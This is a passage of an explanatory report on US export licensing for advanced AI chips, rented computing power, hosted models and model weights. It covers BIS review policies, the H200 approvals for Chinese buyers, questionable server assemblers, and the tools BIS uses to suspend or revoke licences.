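# Conditional export licences and suspension triggers for advanced AI chips, cloud computing and model access

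## What an export licence is, and the two approaches to granting one

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a stated use, often with conditions attached. Governments have long required such licences for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to limit who obtains the most powerful chips for training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants the licences and writes the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2023) said the chip controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

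A government that wants to allow some of this trade can either assess the risk before granting a licence and refuse if the risk is too high, or grant the licence on conditions and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The choice matters because a delivered chip keeps working even if the licence is later withdrawn.

### From control list to penalty

US export licensing for these items rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act authorises BIS to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised exports of them and require licences. The list gives each kind of item a code, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the code together with the destination, the recipient and the use, and some exceptions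 waive the requirement. The Act also covers re-exports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so the rules still apply to a chip after its first delivery.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which judges the application together with other agencies. The review policy sets the starting presumption, if there is one. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve. In case-by-case review, they start with no presumption.

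The licence requirement and the review policy are easy to confuse, because a change in either can be reported as a "loosening" or "tightening". The requirement determines whether an exporter has to apply for a licence, and the review policy determines how officials judge the application. When BIS eased sales to China of the H200, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, in January 2026, every sale still needed a licence. BIS had only replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, since companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. In November 2026 BIS changed the requirement instead, so that exporters who could ordinarily ship advanced chips to Thailand or Malaysia without a licence now had to apply for one.

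Officials can approve an application with conditions, such as who may use the chips or how the buyer must guard them. Outsiders seldom learn what the conditions are. When a commenter asked BIS to publish figures on licences pending, refused or issued with restrictive conditions, BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold such information, with limited exceptions for Congress, unless it finds that release serves the national interest.

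After delivery, enforcement rests mainly on penalties. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes several recent cases. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. BIS alleged that the company had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows. Such large penalties give exporters a strong reason to check their customers. Penalties can also come long after delivery. The German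 company Bosch was penalised about $36 million in June 2026 under a rule BIS introduced in 2020.

### How the US chip rules developed

On 7 October 2022, BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, targeting China. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended licensing to the whole world and to some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations. In January 2026 BIS introduced case-by-case review for the H200, and in June 2026 a US order suspended foreign access to two models from Anthropic, an American AI developer. In November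 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

### Which chips

US thresholds rest on total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. In simplified form:

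TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers processed

Multiplying by bit length makes chips that work on short numbers comparable with chips that work on long ones. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips concerned. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That gives the H200 a TPP of roughly 16,000, or about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

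The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only to chips below 21,000 TPP, and the H200 is well below that limit. TPP doesn't take memory into account. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, although its memory is larger and faster, which matters a lot for running big models. BIS therefore included a second limit in the rule, 6,500 gigabytes per second, on the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory.

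### Which buyers

The strictest treatment applies to Country Group D:5, the part of the EAR's country tables listing countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department decides which countries those are, and the 22 now listed include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). US chip rules treat Macau the same way, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because BIS bases D:5 on the arms embargo list, a decision about arms sales can change how chips are treated. The State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 in February 2026.

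Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. If the rule depended only on location, a Chinese company could easily avoid it by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so an exporter has to trace that chain through any holding companies in between. Crowell & Moring (2026) advise exporters to examine who ultimately owns each customer, whatever its address.

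For about a year it was unclear whether this requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful class of chips, to another section of the regulations as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that the requirement had applied throughout because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. On 17 June BIS added in a set of frequently asked questions (2026) that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing the chips. BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

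Under the January 2026 rule, an application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai can receive case-by-case review, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. The ultimate-parent requirement is separate from the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), but the ultimate-parent requirement remains in force.

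### Prior assessment and suspension triggers

In a prior assessment, the authority judges the risk before it grants a licence. A suspension trigger is an event or finding that leads the authority to halt a licence, or access, it has already granted. Prior assessment depends on a forecast of the buyer's conduct, while a suspension trigger works only if somebody notices what the buyer has done.

Suppose a Thai-owned data-centre operator in Thailand orders 1,000 H200s from an American supplier, for delivery in five lots of 200, one every two months. The chips total about 16 million TPP.

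Under prior assessment, officials examine the operator before the first lot of chips leaves. They want to know who ultimately owns the operator, who will rent the chips, how the operator will protect the building, and whether the Thai authorities would help if chips disappeared. In the US, BIS weighs the strength of a country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement for Thailand and the four other countries that the November 2026 rule singles out, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials then either refuse the licence or allow all 1,000 chips to be exported based on the operator's circumstances on the day of the application, although its customers may be quite different a year later.

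With a suspension trigger, the authority does most of its checking after it grants the licence. At the start, it identifies the operator and has it accept conditions, such as reporting its large customers every quarter, letting inspectors count the chips, and not renting to companies with a parent in a D:5 country. If the authority learns from a report in the fifth month that a company with a parent in Shanghai has rented most of the capacity, it can suspend the licence, and the last 400 chips stay with the supplier. The first 600 are already running in Thailand. The authority can threaten penalties and refuse future orders, but it cannot turn those chips off. If the report came in the ninth month, after the last delivery, suspending the licence would not hold back any chips.

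Most real systems mix the two. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales relies mainly on prior assessment, with certifications by the exporter and independent testing of the chips before they ship, but the buyer is also expected to keep screening its customers for unauthorised remote use. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must look into a data centre's customers before they ship, and if the data centre later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, that change itself needs a licence. However, conditions alone do not create a suspension trigger. If nobody can check a condition, or the authority has no power to act on it, the system still depends entirely on the forecast made at the start.

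### What the exporter still holds

The Thai operator's customers want computing power, and buying chips is only one way to get it. Governments can control four things, and the supplier's position after the deal differs for each.

- A chip: once it is delivered, the supplier holds only the prospect of further business, such as later orders, repairs and spare parts.
- Rented computing power, or remote access: the provider keeps the chips and can close the account, though the customer keeps whatever it has already computed, including any model it has trained and copied out.
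- Hosted model access, where the customer uses a model over a network: the developer or its cloud provider keeps the model on its own servers and can refuse the next request, while the customer keeps the answers it has had.
- Model weights: the developer still has its own copy but has no hold over the one it sent, which the recipient can run and duplicate at will.

These differences determine what share of the continuing harm stops when the authority withdraws a licence or access. This share, called the reach of a suspension, is greatest for services (rented computing power and hosted models) and smallest for chips and weights.

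US law has not covered chips, rented computing power, hosted models and model weights evenly. Chips have had controls the longest. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links that gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced AI chips. BIS responded to the gap with the November 2026 rule. Hosted models came under control through the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The AI Diffusion Rule had given model weights their own entry on the control list, but the November 2026 rule deleted it,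 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights are the hardest of the four for a developer to take back, so a government that wanted to control them would have to rely almost entirely on prior assessment, which the deleted entry would have required worldwide.

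## Assessing the risk before a licence is granted

The best-documented prior assessment is the one required by the BIS rule of 15 January 2026 on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. BIS published what an exporter must prove about the chips and the buyer, and a US House committee later published many of the resulting decisions.

On 8 December 2025, before BIS wrote the rule, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump had concluded that the sales carried a lower risk because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reported that officials meant to keep Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the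 state of the art and dependent on American technology, while controlling the volume through licences. Executives at American AI companies told him they feared that Chinese firms would use the chips to undercut them around the world. Officials reviewing applications therefore worked under a policy that already favoured some sales, and they had to decide which buyers could have the chips, how many, and on what terms.

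### Which chips, and by which route

AMD's MI325X, like the H200, falls below the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure counts every memory chip that works directly with the processor, including those in the same package. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a model that Nvidia or AMD designed later for Chinese customers would not qualify.

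The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. The same chips still face a presumption of denial if they travel to China from a third country (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced*). Factories in Taiwan assemble the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China.

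An exporter either submits nine certifications with its application or promises to file them before the chips leave, so BIS may approve a sale before it has seen all the evidence. An exporter that does neither faces the presumption of denial.

### What BIS can verify

The most reliable evidence concerns the chip itself. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample it has chosen from the batch to check that the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and it may not have an owner from a Country Group D:5 country or a financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case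 review until they find another. These tests would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under the H200's name, but they do not show who will use the chip.

Several certifications concern supply to American customers. The exporter reports how many units it has shipped in the United States and explains any change to the chip's specifications since launch. It has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American customers. It must also stay within a cap:

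TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both sides of the formula cover the same chip model, from its first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, at roughly 16,000 TPP each, it could export up to 500,000. A chip that has sold well in the United States for years therefore starts with a high export limit.

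BIS can check the shipment totals against a company's accounts. The claim about factory capacity is harder to check because it depends on what the factory would have made instead. The cap limits how much computing power reaches China, but BIS cannot tell from the supply figures whether the chips are going to an online retailer or a missile laboratory.

### What rests on the buyer's word

The exporter also has to describe how the buyer will protect the site and which KYC procedures the buyer uses to screen remote customers. Somebody could inspect the building to check its security, but a written screening procedure is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that staff will follow it.

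BIS also asks for a list of the buyer's intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Officials can check those names against existing blacklists. But the list covers only the customers the buyer plans to serve when the application is made, and a cloud company can take on new ones soon after the licence is granted.

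The remaining certifications concern future conduct. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military or intelligence use or for weapons of mass destruction, that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale, and that no prohibited user will have remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's agreement, pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence. Nvidia and AMD depend on the buyer for most of this information. BIS has promised to routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

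Chinese procurement records give some idea of how far BIS can rely on the promise about remote access. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Later in the year its management school bought two H200s from a little-known supplier. The records contain little information about where the chips came from. The January contracts could not have involved licensed chips, because no licensed H200 had yet reached China. But they show that a blacklisted university can rent advanced chips through small domestic companies, which is the kind of access BIS is relying on licensed buyers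 to prevent.

Such demand was visible before BIS wrote the rule. A Reuters review published in NDTV's *Explained* (2025) found that a Chinese air force medical university sought eight H200s in August 2025 to train a large language model.

### The government's 25 per cent share

Trump made the sales conditional on a 25 per cent share for the US government. The BIS rule does not contain this condition, although Eastland and Ford say it does in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Trump imposed it separately, through a proclamation that put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips when their import does not help to build up the American technology supply chain. Flanagan and colleagues explain that chips bound for China would presumably incur the duty when they enter the United States for laboratory testing.

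The roundabout form seems to have a legal reason, as the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described closed-door testimony in December 2026 by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to Meeks's account in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Teter had warned the company that it had no legal or constitutional way simply to hand over profits to the government, and the administration then settled on a tariff.

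The duty does not reduce the risk that a buyer misuses the chips. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which led Meeks to accuse the administration of putting national security up for sale. The sums have been modest so far. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, so the duty would have been about $600 million if it applied to the full sale price.

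### How officials reviewed the applications

The Commerce Department sends licence applications for advanced AI chips to the State, Energy and War (formerly Defense) departments, which have 30 days to respond. If the departments disagree, the President decides, according to Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) reported that in fiscal year 2023 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 38 days to process an export application of any kind, and denied 2 per cent of 37,943 applications. The denial rate is low partly because companies are reluctant to apply when they expect to be refused.

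The H200 reviews took longer, lasting more than half a year according to Nvidia. BIS was short of experienced people at the time. Bloomberg found staff turnover of about 20 per cent, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, insisted on examining nearly every application himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*.

Nvidia pressed officials over the licence conditions. Semafor described a call in January 2026 between Teter and more than a dozen officials working on the terms. Teter told them he was in a meeting with Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and added, "He wants this to go fast." The proposed terms required sellers to identify cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to check the background of buyers ordering more than a few thousand. Teter called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer,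 and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with companies and that four departments sign off on the final versions. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays both the report and the reply.

Chinese buyers commented on the conditions too. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback on planned* (2026) describes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony. According to the summary, the Commerce Department gave Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps from Tencent and Baidu, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies at Kessler's request. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result. Regulators often consult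 the companies they regulate, because a condition that no buyer can meet is useless. But these companies commented on safeguards against their own possible misconduct, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the final terms.

The Entity List, one of the main screening tools, was also out of date. BIS added no companies to it between 9 October 2025 and mid-November 2026, the first yearlong gap since 2008, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. During that gap, officials made all the H200 decisions that Congress has published. A buyer could therefore pass the list check because BIS had stopped adding companies. Former officials have also alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler obstructed investigations into chip smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders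 say*, a spokesman for Lutnick called claims that he interfered "completely false".

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records for these chips under the law's confidentiality exception for Congress (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell about 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter.

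Much of the controversy concerned Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Eastland and Ford give the figures for Tencent and Alibaba and the dates of the listings, and report that BIS approved the requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives separate figures for Baidu and BYD from the committee's data.

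| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Pentagon listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | February 2026 (soon withdrawn), then June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | February 2026 (soon withdrawn), then June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | February 2026 (soon withdrawn), then June 2026 |

Together these four companies received permission for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. That list is separate from the Entity List, and a company's presence on it does not by itself prevent the exporter from making the certifications that BIS requires.

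BIS seems to have limited how many chips large buyers could order more than which of them could order. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May, citing sources, that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips. Alibaba was approved for exactly that number. Tencent's total was twice as high because Nvidia could sell it 75,000 chips and AMD could sell a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The ceiling therefore appears to have applied to each seller separately, so a large customer could double its quota by ordering from both.

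Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department answered that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. It also said that every Nvidia and AMD allocation included a statement that the transfer posed little risk of diversion, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. But if every file contains the same statement, it cannot help officials tell a safe buyer from a risky one.

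Disputes of this kind predate the H200 policy. In the first quarter of 2022, under President Biden, BIS approved 192 of 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023). BIS said that most of those licences covered low-technology goods and other items without significant national security concerns, that licences are generally valid for four years, and that exporters leave a substantial number partly unused.

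### New Matrix and other obscure companies

About two dozen Chinese firms received H200 approvals, some of them far less familiar than Tencent. New York Times reporters looked into a company called New Matrix, which BIS had cleared to assemble the chips into servers (*Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, The Business Times, 2026). When it received approval, New Matrix was at most about a year old, and its registered address was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper. By the autumn it had moved its registration to an office in an industrial park, where the reporters found bare walls and hanging wires, and the property managers had no record of the company.

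Corporate records connected two of New Matrix's main owners with companies linked to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, and its founder Li Bin. BIS had put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The evidence is circumstantial, and it doesn't establish that anyone misused a chip.

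Maginfra, another recently created server assembler with BIS approval, also had a deserted office. Analysts believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. Maginfra and Inspur share staff and patents. Mast called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies".

The certifications are not well suited to companies like New Matrix and Maginfra. BIS asks for details of KYC and physical security at the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips. A server assembler handles the chips before then, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* notes that it is unclear who the two companies' customers were. The exporter also certifies that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, but neither company was on it.

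### Few chips reached China

The House records list the orders as approved but not shipped. In mid-May, Reuters' sources said that Nvidia had made no deliveries. Beijing was the main obstacle because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and had discouraged them from ordering. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

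Deliveries then picked up. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion between August and October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter. On 17 November, two days before Mast released the records, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval. Nvidia did not give a reason.

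Nvidia said the published approvals carried "strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD said it complies with US export law and has rigorous processes to ensure this. It is unclear how many of AMD's approved chips were delivered. Because so few licensed chips were in use by November, the lack of a proven case of misuse is weak evidence that BIS chose the buyers well.

### How foundries deal with unknown customers

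Since January 2025, US rules have required foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. The presumption no longer applies if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the designer is unknown, the foundry has to apply for a licence or turn down the order. The H200 certifications put no comparable burden on a server assembler such as New Matrix to prove who is behind it.

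Until November 2026 the foundry did this screening itself, and its conclusion decided whether it needed a licence. Under the new rule, self-screening alone is no longer enough, and the US government must approve any chip above a performance threshold before a foundry supplies it to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. The change moves the decision from a company that earns money from the order to government officials, who still have to find out who the customer is.

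### Missing information and disputed judgement

The approvals for Tencent were a matter of judgement, because officials already had the relevant information. The Pentagon had listed the company months before the first H200 application and was one of the agencies reviewing the sales. Whether the approvals were wrong depends largely on what one thinks the policy is for, and better data about Tencent would not have settled that. Tencent is an obvious customer if the aim is to keep China's largest technology companies using American chips, but approving its full request is hard to defend if the aim is to keep advanced chips away from companies that may help the Chinese military.

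The New Matrix approval looks more like a failure of information, though the information was easy to obtain. The reporters relied on corporate records and visits to the listed address. The empty office became known only after the approval, but a reviewer could have noticed in the spring that the company was new, that it shared an address with thousands of others, and that its owners had ties to a blacklisted fund. BIS has not published its reasoning, so officials may have known all this and accepted the risk, in which case the approval was also a failure of judgement.

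Officials could not have learned through research who would rent the licensed chips a year later. BIS could have limited that risk by approving fewer chips or approving only buyers that don't rent out computing power, or it could have arranged checks after delivery. According to Meeks, Teter told lawmakers that he was not aware of Nvidia verifying any H200s after shipment.

The Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after the H200 licences had been approved but when hardly any of the licensed chips had reached China. BIS could have treated the listing as a reason to suspend those licences and review them before most of the chips shipped.

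## How a licence is suspended or revoked

BIS could have suspended the H200 licences for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026 without showing that any of them had misused a chip, because it can withdraw any export licence at any time. It can also stop trade it used to allow by telling one company that a product now needs a licence, barring a person from US exports for a period, putting a foreign company on the Entity List, or removing a special authorisation that let a buyer receive goods without individual licences. The method it uses determines how much it has to prove and how well a company can challenge the action.

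### Withdrawing the licence

Under *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers licence applications, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence, wholly or partly, without notice. If the goods have already left, it can order the carrier to bring them back or unload them at any port of call. *Protective administrative measures*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), also lets BIS withdraw licence exceptions without notice. These exceptions are standing waivers that let exporters ship without applying for a licence.

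BIS doesn't have to meet any standard of proof to suspend or revoke a licence. Until 2011 it could act only when it knew that somebody had broken the rules or was about to. It removed that test in *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2011), explaining that it also wanted to stop licensed exports in which the United States "may subsequently have an interest, including a foreign policy interest". BIS can therefore act solely because of a dispute with the buyer's government.

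A company applying for a licence has more protection than one that already holds one. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must write to the applicant within five days of that decision, giving the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the reasons. The applicant then has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the refusal is final. Part 750 contains no such steps for a company whose licence BIS suspends. That company can use the EAR's general appeals procedure, but there it can only ask the Under Secretary who heads BIS to reconsider.

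A licence can become invalid without any decision by BIS. If the applicant lied or concealed a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. For example, if an application for H200s hid who was behind the buyer, every shipment under the licence would count as unlicensed, and the exporter could face penalties for all of them. A takeover of a company named on the licence counts as a material change, and the exporter should apply for a new licence.

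### Is-informed letters and the H20

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling one company that a specific export now needs a licence. BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will be put to a prohibited use, such as in certain Chinese supercomputers. A letter can result from a decision by the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signs these letters, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the committee's rules. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or warn the company beforehand. The company's practical remedy is to apply for the licence.

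Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H200, to stay below the US thresholds so that it could sell the chip in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, because customers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages to investors the next day. According to Miller Chevalier, the restrictions applied to certain companies' AI chips. AMD reported a similar requirement for its chip for the Chinese market.

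Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and the chips it had already delivered kept working. It reported that it could not ship a further $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

On 14 July 2025, about three months after the first notice, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. BIS issued the first ones in August. By then, officials had said they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue, an early version of the 25 per cent share later attached to the H200. The licence requirement remained in force throughout, but BIS had moved from blocking the sales to approving some of them. Officials attributed the change to the trade talks with China and the age of the chip, and did not cite new evidence about supercomputers. By late August Nvidia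 had shipped nothing under the new licences, partly because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying.

The H20 letter took effect very quickly, and BIS could send it without accusing any particular buyer. But it came with no terms that Nvidia or its customers could meet to have the restriction lifted, leaving the government free to offer to lift it in exchange for something else.

### Temporary denial orders

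A temporary denial order bars a named person or company from taking part in exports covered by the EAR. The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement issues it at BIS's request, and the person learns of it only when it is already in force. The eCFR's *Temporary denials* requires BIS to show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". BIS can do this without knowing when a violation will happen, and it can argue that one is likely because the earlier conduct was deliberate or covert.

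Each order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it any number of times, for up to 180 days each time, or up to a year if the violations appear to form a continuing pattern. The person subject to the order can oppose a renewal and ask for a hearing. They can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision to the Under Secretary. The order stays in force during the appeal.

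A Belgian case shows how little an appeal may achieve. In August 2022 BIS issued an order against Hans De Geetere and his company, alleging that he had obtained or tried to obtain US goods under false pretences for prohibited users. The order expired in February 2023. De Geetere appealed three years later, citing new evidence from the Belgian government, and BIS dismissed the appeal in May 2026 because there was no longer an order to overturn (Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026)). The judge added that even if the order had still been in force, the appeal could not have made BIS correct its public record or investigate its own statements.

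US Coast Guard judges hear these appeals, and a gap in their department's funding delayed De Geetere's by nearly three months. A similar delay would take up almost half the term of a 180-day order. By the time he appealed, BIS had also put him on the Entity List, where listings have no expiry date.

### The Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register, 2025). This standard is far lower than the one for proving a crime. When BIS broadened the grounds for listing, it made clear that the conduct need not involve American goods (Federal Register, 2008).

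The committee votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless its members unanimously agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list unless another department takes the dispute to more senior officials and, ultimately, the President. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it and submit supporting evidence, but it can't use BIS's general appeals procedure to challenge the answer. Suing is also difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual rules on court review of government agencies.

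### Validated end-user status

A company with validated end-user status can receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each export. The review committee must agree unanimously to grant this status but can revoke it by majority vote. The Entity List's voting rules also make it easier to restrict trade than to lift restrictions.

On 2 September 2025 BIS published a notice removing three chip plants in China from the programme: Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China). The plants had about four months to prepare before the change took effect on 31 December. BIS estimated that suppliers would have to file about 1,000 more licence applications a year, according to PRIA's summary of the notice, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

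BIS presented the removal as closing a loophole that favoured foreign chipmakers over American ones, and did not accuse the plants of misconduct. It said it intended to license whatever the plants needed to keep operating, but not goods for expanding them or upgrading their technology. At the end of December, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK hynix had received licences for 2026, so their suppliers could keep delivering.

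The plants lost a standing permission and had to rely on one that the US government could decline to renew. BIS could then limit their growth without shutting them down, and it did not need evidence of diversion to do so.

### The parts of a trigger

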